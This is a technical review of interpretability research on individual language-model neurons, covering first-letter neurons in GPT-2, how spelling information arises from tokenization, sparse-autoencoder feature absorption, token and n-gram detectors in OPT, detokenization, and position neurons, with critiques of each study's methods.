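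Kaushal and Mahowald report F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 93.7 for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 84.3 for GPT-2. These figures are probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that the figures match the original paper's results for the letter z alone. The original paper's text fits this correction. It gives GPT-J scores above 93 for the easiest letters, which are rare, and between 83 and 86 for four of the vowels, so an average of 93.7 over the whole alphabet is unlikely.

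Sato and Sasano repeated the measurement over all letters and found accuracies of 88.0% for GPT-J and 79.4% for GPT-2. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do better than chance just by estimating length. When Sato and Sasano matched the lengths, the accuracies fell to 84.0% and 75.5%. GPT-2's embeddings therefore contain information about spelling, though it is far from complete.

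Token embeddings may represent the first letter better than later ones. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that the embedding layer lacks full information about characters, especially after the first, and that models reconstruct the rest in their middle and later layers. Kaushal and Mahowald found a much smaller advantage, with their GPT-J probe detecting a letter in 95.2% of cases when it came first in the token and 94.5% when it came second. But the probe only had to detect whether a token contained the letter, and an embedding could encode that "short" contains an h without encoding its position.

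### Where the information comes from

One possible reason models learn the spelling of their tokens is that tokenizers split words inconsistently. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for " dictionary" with a leading space, but splits "dictionary" without the space into "d" and "ictionary". Kaushal and Mahowald also give "dictionaries", which becomes "d", "iction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary", which becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". A model that knows how its tokens are spelled can treat all these sequences as versions of one word without learning each separately. From a sample of the Pile, Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word such as "dictionary" has over 200 tokenizations, counting variants and misspellings.

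This would suit alphabet neurons well, because the token "d" appears where " dictionary" might have. Training could then move the letter's embedding towards those of words that begin with it. That link is an inference that no one seems to have tested.

To test this idea, Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple word vectors, which predict a word from its neighbours, on text whose tokenization they varied at random. With GPT-J's normal tokenizer, the probes scored 63.2. The score rose to 66.0 when 5% of words received a random alternative split, but fell to 62.3 when half did. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that too much variation leaves too few examples of each token in a small corpus. The effect is consistent but small, the vectors are much simpler than a transformer, and the experiment doesn't separate misspellings from other causes of variation.

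Sato and Sasano trained whole transformers, with the same depth and width as GPT-2 small, on altered text. In one version they replaced each vocabulary item with a random string, always the same one, which preserves grammar and meaning but breaks any link between meaning and spelling. In another they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred. They trained each version with a normal tokenizer and with whole words as tokens, then probed the embeddings for letters:

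| Training text | Accuracy with word pieces | Accuracy with whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each vocabulary item | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters throughout | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The 58.2% is surprising because random letters have no spelling to learn. The information comes from the tokenizer, which builds tokens by merging pairs of adjacent letters in a fixed order of priority. If "bc" has a high priority, the tokenizer will usually merge b and c when they are adjacent, so a token that ends in b rarely comes right before one that begins with c. Tokens that begin with the same letter therefore tend to follow the same kinds of token, and a model can learn that pattern without access to the letters themselves.

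But this source may provide little information about the first letters of words. Sato and Sasano built an artificial tokenizer with known merge rules and measured accuracy separately for each letter position. The probe detected first letters with 73.8% accuracy for tokens from inside a word, but only 49.8%, no better than guessing, for tokens with a preceding space, which begin a word. The artificial tokenizer always merges the space with the first letter first, so the result may not hold exactly for GPT-2. But the reason for it, that a space comes before the first letter of a word whatever that letter is, probably still applies in part.

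In English, some letters rarely follow others within a word, so one piece of a word restricts what the next can contain. Sato and Sasano isolated this effect by cutting words into blocks of three letters, so "enterprise" becomes "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Accuracy was 80.3% for blocks inside words and 50.1% for blocks that began them. With a normal tokenizer, short tokens that begin words reached 75.3%. Sato and Sasano attribute the 25-point difference between these tokens and the blocks that begin words to merge rules. Some of the difference may instead arise because a normal tokenizer keeps many short words whole, while the block "the" can be either the article or the start of "theory".

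Meaning and grammar can give some information about a word's first letter. Many English words that begin with "sl" have to do with sliding, and many that begin with "gr" have to do with grasping, so words with similar embeddings share letters slightly more often than chance. In the models with whole-word tokens, breaking the link between meaning and spelling reduced accuracy to exactly 50%. Much of the grammatical information concerns endings, though. About 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with 12% of all words, which doesn't help identify the first letter. When Kaushal and Mahowald gave their probes only grammatical labels, the better of two versions scored 61.2, well below the probes that used GPT-J's embeddings.

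Training text also contains words spelled out letter by letter, such as "t h e". If models learned spelling mainly from these, the most frequent words would probably be the easiest to probe for spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald found that, if anything, more frequent words were slightly harder to probe.

They tested alphabetical lists in a similar way. A list of words under "S" puts words with the same first letter next to each other, which should make first letters much easier to detect than later ones. The difference between 95.2% and 94.5% is too small for lists to be the main source of knowledge about letters in general. It is weaker evidence about alphabet neurons, which respond to the first letter in particular. Lists could still help group words by their first letter. Sato and Sasano likewise say they couldn't rule out word lists and spelling rules in the training data.

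Abbreviations are a natural candidate because they replace a word with its first letter, as in "J. Smith" for "John Smith". Neither study tested them. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of model components, lists a neuron in layer 6 of GPT-2 small with two descriptions, "the letter N" and an automatically generated one about abbreviations and initials. Neither description has an accuracy score, so the entry is only an illustration. Single letters in ordinary text are often initials, so a neuron for initials could be mistaken for a neuron for a letter unless someone tests it on other uses of that letter.

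The evidence supports several sources and is strongest for letters inside words. For the first letter of a word, inconsistent tokenization and meaning seem the most likely sources, and lists and abbreviations are also plausible.

### Gaps in first-letter detectors

A neuron that responds on average to tokens beginning with "s" may still miss many of them, and research on sparse autoencoders gives a reason to check. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors from a few directions, called latents, out of a large learned set. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect first letters in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

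One latent in layer 3 appeared to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't respond to " short", although the model can spell that word and a simple linear probe classified it correctly. A latent that responds to variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it added roughly the same amount of first-letter information. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had little effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the latent's "starts with S" component.

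Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and attribute it to the autoencoder's training, which penalizes the use of many latents at once. Every "short" starts with an s, so one latent that represents both the word and its first letter incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents. In a small artificial example with four features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever both were present. The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses their first-letter test to measure it.

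There seems to be no published test of whether alphabet neurons have similar gaps. The cause that Chanin and colleagues identified doesn't apply directly, because GPT-2's training has no penalty on the number of active neurons, but gaps could arise in a simpler way. In the dot-product example above, a token that begins with s but has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the letter would have a pre-activation of −0.4, and the neuron would miss it. An average activation of 0.5 over all tokens that begin with s wouldn't reveal such gaps, because the neuron could have an activation of 0.5 on every token or 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Measuring each neuron's activation on every token in the vocabulary that begins with its letter, and comparing the misses with those of a linear probe, would show whether alphabet neurons have similar gaps.

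Near-duplicate alphabet neurons might detect different variants of a letter. Chanin and colleagues found two autoencoder latents for the letter L in layer 0, one for tokens that begin with a lower-case l and one for tokens that begin with a capital. Gurnee and colleagues don't say whether the duplicate alphabet neurons differ by case.

### What the neurons might do

No one seems to have published an experiment that switches off alphabet neurons specifically and measures the effect, so any account of how models use them is conjecture. The neurons recur across seeds and the embeddings contain first-letter information, but this shows only that GPT-2 represents first letters. Chanin and colleagues show that Gemma-2-2B uses such information, but they used prompts that ask for a word's first letter, a task that rarely comes up in ordinary text.

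Some evidence suggests that spelling also helps models predict ordinary text. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added information about each token's characters to its embedding and reported improvements on standard benchmarks as well as spelling tasks, in models with 40 million to 800 million parameters.

Alphabet neurons might help a model predict how the next word begins. After "World Health Organization (", an abbreviation that starts with W is likely, and in an alphabetical list the next entry probably starts with the same letter as the last. The model would have to detect the first letter of an earlier word, carry that information forward through attention, and raise the scores of tokens that begin with that letter. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found 114 autoencoder latents in a model's final layer that are suited to the last step, because they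 raise or lower the scores of many tokens with the same first letter. These "alphabet latents" concern the next token, whereas alphabet neurons respond to the current one. No one has shown that the two are connected, and the latents come from a different kind of analysis.

Researchers could hold each alphabet neuron for one letter in GPT-2, including near-duplicates, at its average activation and compare the change in loss on abbreviations, alphabetical lists and ordinary prose.

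## Token and n-gram detectors in the OPT models

OPT also has neurons that respond to a single word. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found them by a different method in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They recorded only whether each neuron was on or off, then looked at which tokens had switched it on. Some neurons fire almost only on a small group of tokens, and these token detectors are the OPT counterpart of GPT-2's unigram neurons. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fire on particular sequences of tokens, which a model needs to recognize whenever its tokenizer has split a word.

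### The design of the OPT study

Voita and colleagues studied eight OPT models, from 125 million parameters (about the size of GPT-2 small) to 66 billion. They ran the models on over 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, mathematics problems and code. They loaded one layer at a time, so even the 66B model needed only one graphics processor.

With ReLU, a neuron is either on or off, but the on/off record leaves out how strongly it fires, so an activation of 0.05 counts as much as one of 5. The correlations in the GPT-2 seed study give large activations far more weight. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on each of 1,000 occurrences of "weather" and 0.05 on 200 other tokens. It would correlate almost perfectly with a pure "weather" detector. But one in six of its firings would be on another token, which is too many under the rule that Voita and colleagues used.

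### The rule for a token detector

The rule has three steps:

1. Find the smallest set of tokens that accounts for at least 95% of the neuron's firings, and keep the neuron only if this set has one to five tokens.
2. List the tokens that the neuron covers, meaning that it fires on at least 95% of their occurrences.
3. Count the neuron as a token detector if the covered tokens together account for at least 95% of its firings.

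Voita and colleagues left out the beginning-of-sentence marker, because it accounts for most of the firings of many neurons.

Here is an invented neuron that fires 1,000 times:

| Token | Occurrences | Firings | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| " weather" | 600 | 590 | 98% |
| " Weather" | 250 | 245 | 98% |
| "weather" | 130 | 125 | 96% |
| " climate" | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| All others | about 5 million | 20 | almost 0% |

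The neuron is a token detector because the three forms of "weather" account for 960 of its 1,000 firings (96%), and it fires on at least 95% of the occurrences of each form.

Now suppose that "weather" without a space occurs 200 times instead of 130, and the neuron still fires on 125 of them. It now misses more than a third, so it no longer covers that token. The two forms it still covers account for only 83.5% of its firings, so the neuron does not qualify as a detector. It would also fail if it fired on every form of "weather" but also on several hundred unrelated tokens. A detector must fire on nearly every occurrence of its tokens, whatever the preceding text, and rarely on anything else.

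The limit of five applies only to the tokens needed to reach 95% of a detector's firings, so its group can also include rarer forms. One neuron in layer 10 of the 66B model detects seven forms of "school", including " schooling" and the fragment "chool", and another in the same layer detects eight forms of "he" and "him".

The rule is less reliable for rare tokens. If a token occurs fewer than 20 times, a single miss is enough to exclude it. But a neuron that fires only once, on a token that occurs only once, meets every condition. Voita and colleagues don't describe a minimum number of firings, so their count may include some neurons that almost never fire.

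### How many tokens the detectors cover

The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, or about one in every 440 neurons (64 layers of 36,864 each). Together they cover over 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary. The number of detectors generally rises with model size, although the 350M model is an exception to the study's main patterns.

In the smaller OPT models, the number of detectors per layer rises with depth and then falls. Models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer.

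No layer of the 66B model covers more than about 1,500 tokens, so it takes at least seven layers to cover 10,000. Most of the tokens that a layer covers are not covered by any lower layer. For example, a neuron in layer 5 detects "weather" and one in layer 10 detects "school". Voita and colleagues call this behaviour ensemble-like, meaning that each layer adds its own contribution to the residual stream, whereas in a sequential arrangement each layer would mainly rework the results of the layer below. They relate this to earlier findings that removing or reordering a transformer's layers often has little effect on its performance.

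"Ensemble-like" here means that different neurons perform different parts of a task. This is almost the opposite of the ensembling hypothesis about GPT-2's near-duplicate neurons, in which several neurons perform the same task.

Voita and colleagues' suggestion that the layers cooperate is less clearly supported, because they don't compare the overlap between layers with what chance would produce. If the lower layers already cover 10,000 of 50,000 tokens and the next layer picks 1,500 at random, 80% of its tokens will be new on average. But if detectors form mainly for the 15,000 most common tokens, only one-third of a random choice would be new, and mostly new tokens would be good evidence that layers avoid repeating each other. Layers can also share a token. For example, the six Llama neurons that act after "an" are each in a different layer.

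### Suppression of the current token

To see how the detectors affect predictions, Voita and colleagues projected their output weights onto the vocabulary. For neuron $j$ and token $t$, the projection is

$$s_{j,t} = \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j$$

where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$. When the neuron has activation $a_j$, it directly adds $a_j s_{j,t}$ to the score of $t$ as the next token, apart from the effect of the final normalization. Sorting the vocabulary by $s_{j,t}$ puts the tokens that the neuron promotes at the top and those that it suppresses at the bottom. Earlier researchers had interpreted neurons by the top of this list, and Voita and colleagues examined both ends.

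The "weather" neuron in layer 5 promotes " patterns" (0.11), " conditions" (0.10), " pattern" (0.10), " condition" (0.08) and "proof" (0.07). All of these can follow "weather", as in "weather patterns" and "weatherproof". Three of the four tokens that the neuron detects, " weather", " Weather" and "Weather", are near the bottom of the list at −0.07. An activation of 2 adds 0.22 to the score of " patterns" and subtracts 0.14 from the score of " weather". This difference of 0.36 multiplies the probability of " patterns" relative to " weather" by about 1.4, ignoring normalization and later layers.

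The tokens with the lowest values for this neuron are the fragments "bart" and "antry", at −0.08. They have no obvious connection with weather, so values of this size can't all be meaningful. The "school" neuron in layer 10 is a clearer case. It promotes "girl", "boy", "House" and " district" by about 0.1, and forms of "school" have the lowest values, from −0.12 to −0.15.

Over 80% of the token detectors in the study have output weights that point away from their triggers. If output weights were unrelated to triggers, about half would. The tokens that a detector suppresses most are not always its triggers. For the neuron that detects forms of "he" and "him", the four most suppressed tokens are forms of "his", which is not one of its triggers.

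Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons remove information about the current token. The residual stream starts out representing the current token and must end up representing a prediction of the next one. They argue that the model explicitly removes the current token rather than just obscuring it with later additions. This is useful because OPT, like GPT-2, ties its input and output embeddings, so an embedding of "weather" left in the stream would favour predicting "weather" again.

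However, the same weights have a simpler explanation, which is that words rarely repeat immediately. Lowering the score of "weather" after "weather" therefore improves the prediction whether or not the model needs to remove information about the current token. With tied embeddings, subtracting the token's embedding and lowering the score of a repeat are the same operation, so the output weights can't show which of these explains the suppression.

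They also don't show that any information disappears. If the stream has a component of 1.0 in the direction of "weather" and the detector subtracts 0.3, the remaining 0.7 still identifies the word. Subtracting 1.3 would leave −0.3, which also identifies it. Only subtracting exactly 1.0 would erase the word from that direction, and even then the increased likelihood of " patterns" and "proof" would indicate a good deal about the current word.

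The projection also assumes that the neuron's output goes straight to the unembedding. In the 66B model, nearly 60 layers come after layer 5, and any of them can use or cancel that output. An ablation would test the claim more directly. If switching off the "weather" detector made a repeat of "weather" more likely, that would confirm that the detector suppresses the word. If a probe could also read the current word more easily from later layers, that would support the claim that the detector removes information. Voita and colleagues report neither test.

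The late GPT-2 neurons that lower the scores of next tokens such as years differ from the OPT detectors, which suppress the token the model has just read. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that the GPT-2 neurons activate far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress, so these neurons seem to moderate a plausible prediction.

### From tokens to sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* tokens, so a bigram has two and a trigram three. A neuron can detect a sequence only if attention has already copied information about the earlier tokens to the current position.

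Once that has happened, one neuron can detect the bigram. Suppose its input weights contribute 3 to the pre-activation if the previous token was "social" and 3 if the current token is "security", and its bias is −4. The pre-activation is 2 for "social security", −1 if only one of the words is present, and −4 if neither is. With ReLU, the neuron fires only on the pair. A trigram detector could work the same way with three contributions of 3 and a bias of −7.

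To find trigram detectors, Voita and colleagues changed one number in the rule for tokens. A neuron qualifies if 1 to 50 trigrams account for at least 95% of its firings and it meets the two other conditions. Larger models had more trigram detectors, and each layer again covered mostly new trigrams. The number of covered trigrams jumped at 30 billion parameters, which Voita and colleagues take as a sign that larger models can represent new families of features.

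Some of the jump at 30 billion parameters may come from neurons that detect rare single tokens, because the looser rule can also count these as trigram detectors. Suppose a neuron fires on every occurrence of one rare surname, regardless of the words before it. If the surname occurs 40 times, each time after a different pair of tokens, the neuron fires on every occurrence of 40 different trigrams and counts as a trigram detector, although it responds to only one token. To exclude such neurons, one would check that a neuron stays off when the last token of its trigram follows other words.

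In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to the previous token, whatever the current one is. They first came across a neuron that activates when the previous token contains a comma. They then reran their tests for unigram neurons with every label moved one token to the right. In "However, the", for example, the label "contains a comma" moves from the comma to "the". They found many more such neurons this way, most often in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 24.

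Previous-token neurons duplicate information that later attention heads can still get by attending to the previous token itself. This makes ablations harder to interpret. If switching off one of these neurons changes little, the model may not use information about the previous token, or it may get that information by another route.

### How early layers join word pieces

In detokenization, early layers combine the pieces of a split word, such as "Har" and "vard", into a representation of the whole word. Sequence detectors could contribute to this, but most recent work examines attention and whole MLPs rather than single neurons.

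*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examines how the first attention layer of GPT-2 small determines which tokens to combine. It splits the attention score into six parts. One part depends only on the two tokens involved, so it can be calculated for any pair without running the model. With "iens" as the current token, " sap" gets the highest score of all 50,257 tokens in heads 4 and 7, as in "sapiens". "Al", as in "Aliens", comes second in head 7. Head 7 also links " Jackson" to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

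To check that the pattern held beyond a few chosen examples, the team compared the scores with the frequencies of token pairs in OpenWebText. For head 7, the average AUROC was 0.88. AUROC measures how well the scores separate tokens that often come before the current one from those that don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other parts of the attention score depend on position and favour nearby tokens, so the first layer tends to attend to nearby tokens that are likely to belong with the current one. But the analysis covers only one layer, and it doesn't show what happens to the pieces afterwards or how the model avoids joining tokens that are already complete words.

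In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested the process in twelve models by forcing them to read single-token words, such as "table", in two pieces, such as "ta" and "ble". They measured success by what they call canonicity, the cosine similarity just before the final layer between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the intact word. In Llama2-7B, the top prediction matched that of the intact word for 78% of the splits in the highest fifth by canonicity and 24% of those in the lowest fifth.

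Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with unsuccessful ones that share a piece. For example, "po" + "or" reproduces "poor" well, with a canonicity of 0.91, but "err" + "or" reproduces "error" badly, at 0.48. The last piece is the same, so the difference must come from what attention carries over from the first piece. They copied the output of one attention layer from the successful run into the unsuccessful one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Copying the output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap on average, the most for any single component.

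The results were reversed for pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo". Copying the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the output of that layer's MLP closed 53%. Together, these results are good evidence that attention carries over information about the earlier piece and the MLP then combines it with the current one. Copying the attention output also has a much stronger effect for word pieces than for ordinary text. On the same measure, it closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

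All twelve models had both stages, but not all at the same depth. To compare them, Busigin and Pinter copied the whole residual stream at the last piece after each layer:

| Model | How it handles position | Gap closed after layer 1 | First layer to close 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | RoPE | 82.8% | 1 |
| Llama2-7B | RoPE | 60.5% | 2 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned position embeddings | 25.8% | 7 |
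| OPT-6.7B | Learned position embeddings | 15.7% | 10 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned position embeddings | 4.0% | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned position embeddings | 2.3% | 7 |

RoPE and ALiBi build the distance between two tokens into the attention computation. Models with learned position embeddings, including OPT and GPT-2, must compute it from two absolute positions. Busigin and Pinter suggest this is why these models need more layers, but they haven't tested the idea. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are useful to compare because they share a tokenizer and training text, although they also differ in size.

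The concentration in layer 1 therefore does not hold for OPT or GPT-2. The larger GPT-2 models join word pieces mostly after layer 1, even though the first attention layer of GPT-2 small already attends more to the right pieces. That fits with the previous-token neurons in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 medium, but no one seems to have tested whether those neurons help join the pieces.

Busigin and Pinter also argue that the MLP doesn't work by discrete lookup, in which a matching input retrieves a stored result. When they scaled the output of Llama2-7B's layer 1 MLP by a factor rising from 0 to 1, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence against on/off detectors, because they scaled the output after every neuron had already responded to its input. A lookup that retrieved exactly the right vector would also have a gradual effect if they scaled that vector the same way. Varying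 the strength of the MLP's input would be a better test.

The study is also limited to words that have their own token, whereas detokenization probably matters most for rare words and names that don't.

### One neuron or many

The clearest evidence on whether single neurons detect sequences comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers chose 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they looked for neurons that fire on the full phrase but not when either word appears with a different partner. Unlike the trigram rule for OPT, this condition rules out plain token detectors.

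Many neurons separated a phrase from its near misses almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text they also fired on many different unrelated sequences. One neuron in layer 1 of Pythia-70M fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would have taken it for a detector of German word pieces.

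A group of such neurons can still identify a phrase reliably. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security" and 3 on various other sequences, but no other sequence activates more than one of them. Each neuron alone is misleading because it activates most strongly on other sequences. But their summed activation is 6 on "social security" and at most 3 on anything else, so a threshold of 4.5 separates the two. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

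This way of representing more features than there are neurons is called superposition. It suits n-grams well because only one sequence of a given length can end at each position, so two sequences never need the same neurons at once. Suppose that, in an idealized layer of 4,096 neurons, each sequence activates three neurons by 2 each and no two sequences share more than one neuron. The activations of a sequence's three neurons then sum to 6 when that sequence is present and to at most 2 when any other is. The layer could represent about 2.8 million sequences this way, compared with 4,096 if each had its own neuron. A real network couldn't reach this limit, since each neuron would have to respond to about 2,000 unrelated sequences with a single set of input weights, but even a small fraction of it would be well above 4,096.

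Gurnee and colleagues also found unusually large input weights and large negative biases in the early layers of the Pythia models, as they had predicted for neurons that detect n-grams in superposition. In their later GPT-2 study, universal neurons had much the same profile, which the researchers took as a sign that a neuron responds to only one feature. Both kinds of neuron need to stay off most of the time, so this profile can't distinguish between them.

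The OPT and Pythia results don't necessarily conflict. A large model may detect some sequences with single neurons and the far larger number that remain with combinations of neurons. The OPT models with the most trigram detectors are also several times bigger than any of the Pythia models in the 2023 study. In addition, Gurnee and colleagues used 300 million tokens to examine the Pythia-70M neuron, about 60 times as many as Voita and colleagues used to identify their detectors. A phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 5 million. Some OPT neurons that look like pure detectors may therefore also respond to phrases that the test text didn't contain.

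## Position neurons in OPT and GPT-2

Some neurons respond to a token's position rather than its identity. A position neuron might be on for the first 300 tokens of every text and off afterwards, whether the text is an encyclopedia article or a computer program. Voita and colleagues found such neurons in OPT while looking for neurons that never fire. A few neurons that seemed almost silent fired only at the first few positions of a text, in every kind of data.

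Position neurons had already turned up in translation models. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) ranked neurons by importance in several ways and found that many of the top ones tracked a word's position in the sentence. The paper suggests that position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent, whereas information about the current word often takes many.

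### A test for dependence on position

To find position neurons systematically, Voita and colleagues recorded when each neuron was on in full-length texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code. They then calculated the mutual information between the neuron's state (on or off) and the position, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

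Here $T$ is the number of positions, $f_p$ is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is on at position $p$, and $f$ is the average of $f_p$ over all positions. If the neuron is on equally often at every position, each $f_p$ equals $f$ and the score is 0. Voita and colleagues selected neurons with a score above 0.05.

They don't give the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always on at half of the positions and always off at the other half scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the highest possible score. A neuron that is on 70% of the time in one half of the context and 30% in the other scores 0.08 and passes. One with a 60/40 split scores only 0.02 and fails. In base 2 the scores would be 1.44 times as large, but the same neurons would pass.

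The cutoff also excludes some neurons that depend only on position. A neuron that is on at the first 10 of 2,048 positions and off at the rest scores 0.03, because it is off so often that there is little uncertainty about its state to remove. With natural logarithms, a neuron that fires only at the start of a text must be on for at least 18 positions to pass. The neurons that prompted the search may therefore fail the test.

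Dividing the score by the neuron's entropy, $-f\ln f-(1-f)\ln(1-f)$, would correct for this. The result is 1 if position fully determines whether a neuron fires, however rarely it does, and 0.12 for the neuron with the 70/30 split.

A high score alone doesn't rule out an effect of content, because the beginning of a document differs from the middle. For example, program files often open with a licence notice. But an encyclopedia article, a set of mathematics problems and a program have little in common at position 900, so a neuron with the same pattern in all three is very probably responding to position.

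### Four activation patterns

Voita and colleagues sorted the selected neurons by how their activation frequency changes with position:

| Pattern | Activation frequency | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Rises and falls repeatedly | Reaches exactly 0 and 1 | Comes close to 0 and 1 |
| Both extremes | Has ranges near 0 and ranges near 1, without oscillating | Reaches exactly 0 and 1 | Comes close to 0 and 1 |
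| One extreme | Has ranges near 0 or near 1, but not both | Reaches exactly 0 or 1 | Comes close to 0 or 1 |
| Other | Varies with position but never stays at 0 or 1 | Changes smoothly from one position to the next | Varies erratically between neighbouring positions |

A neuron that reaches both extremes usually works as a threshold: it is on before a certain position and off after it, or the reverse. A neuron that reaches only one extreme is less informative. It may be off for the first 200 positions regardless of the text, and depend on the text after that. Neurons in the "other" group typically have lower mutual information with position than the rest.

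### Ten neurons that divide up the context

The second layer of OPT-125M has ten strongly oscillatory neurons, each active only in certain ranges of positions. Their activation patterns have similar shapes but are shifted relative to one another. The shifts are so regular that the ten neurons together cover every position, and none is redundant.

An invented example shows how such a group could form. Suppose that two coordinates of the residual stream vary with position $p$ as $\cos(2\pi p/500)$ and $\sin(2\pi p/500)$, so that they repeat every 500 tokens. A neuron with input weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ on these coordinates and a bias of −0.951 has the pre-activation

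$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi p}{500}-\varphi\right) - 0.951$$

This is positive for a tenth of each cycle, or 50 positions. The angle $\varphi$ sets where in the cycle those 50 positions fall. Ten neurons with angles 36° apart therefore cover the whole cycle, each switching on as the one before it switches off. Removing any one of them would leave a gap of 50 positions in every cycle.

These ten neurons couldn't distinguish position 30 from position 530, because their pattern repeats every 500 positions. Three threshold neurons that switch at positions 500, 1,000 and 1,500 would solve this for a context of 2,000 tokens. The threshold neurons would identify the cycle, and the oscillatory neurons would identify the place within it. Together, the thirteen neurons would locate a token to within 50 positions, which would take 40 neurons if each block of 50 had its own. Voita and colleagues describe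 the same combination in the smaller OPT models, where many threshold neurons mark wider ranges, and conclude that these models can work out absolute position rather accurately.

The group's regularity is good evidence that the neurons form a system, since ten unrelated neurons would be unlikely to line up so neatly. But it doesn't show whether later layers use them as a system. One could test that by switching off one of the ten neurons and checking whether predictions get worse mainly at the positions it covers.

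### Fewer precise neurons in larger models

Oscillatory neurons are the most common type of position neuron in OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons that reach both extremes also disappear, while those with a single extreme become more common. All these models were trained with position embeddings. Voita and colleagues take the change as a hint that stronger models rely less on absolute position and more on something more meaningful.

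The evidence for this is indirect because the test examines one neuron at a time. Suppose a model has 100 neurons that are each on 60% of the time in the first half of the context and 40% in the second, independently. Each scores 0.02, so the test selects none of them. But on average 60 are on in the first half and 40 in the second, so counting the active neurons identifies the correct half about 98% of the time. A large model could contain as much information about position as a small one but spread it over more neurons. Training probes on the residual streams of all the OPT sizes would show whether the information itself declines as models grow.

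The number of position neurons rises and falls once within roughly the first third of the layers and again within the rest, where the patterns are weaker. In the 1.3B and 2.7B models, neurons with both extremes are the most common type in the first third, and oscillatory neurons are the most common in the rest. Because token and n-gram detectors also appear in the first third, Voita and colleagues suggest that the model first uses position locally, to detect short patterns, and later more globally, to handle longer contexts. No experiment has tested this, and finding position neurons and detectors in the same layers is weak evidence that they serve the same purpose.

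### Training with and without position embeddings

Position embeddings are the obvious source of a position neuron's input. To test whether position neurons can form without them, Voita and colleagues trained two 125M-parameter models for 300,000 batches each, one with position embeddings and one without. They used the standard OPT setup but trained on OpenWebText, which has 3 billion tokens instead of 180 billion.

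The model without position embeddings still developed many strong position neurons. It had threshold neurons, which separate earlier positions from later ones, but no oscillatory neurons.

Voita and colleagues also examined the ordinary model after different amounts of training. It had strong position neurons after 50,000 and 150,000 batches, but oscillatory ones only after 300,000. The team concludes that learning absolute position takes more training.

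If oscillatory neurons form late even with position embeddings, a model without the embeddings might just need more than 300,000 batches to form them. The first experiment therefore shows that position embeddings make oscillatory neurons appear sooner, but not that the embeddings are necessary. Voita and colleagues also describe only one run of each kind, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

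Training length may also contribute to the trend with model size. Developers often train larger models with larger batches, which means fewer updates for the same amount of text. If oscillatory neurons need many updates to form, a large model could lack them because its training ended too early, rather than because it learned something better. Voita and colleagues don't compare the number of updates across the OPT models. Saved checkpoints from a long training run of a large model would help distinguish the two explanations.

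### How attention can reveal position

A language model without position embeddings can detect position because its attention is causal, meaning that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Without this restriction, called a causal mask, the model would have no information about token order. Reordering its input would only reorder its outputs in the same way, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains.

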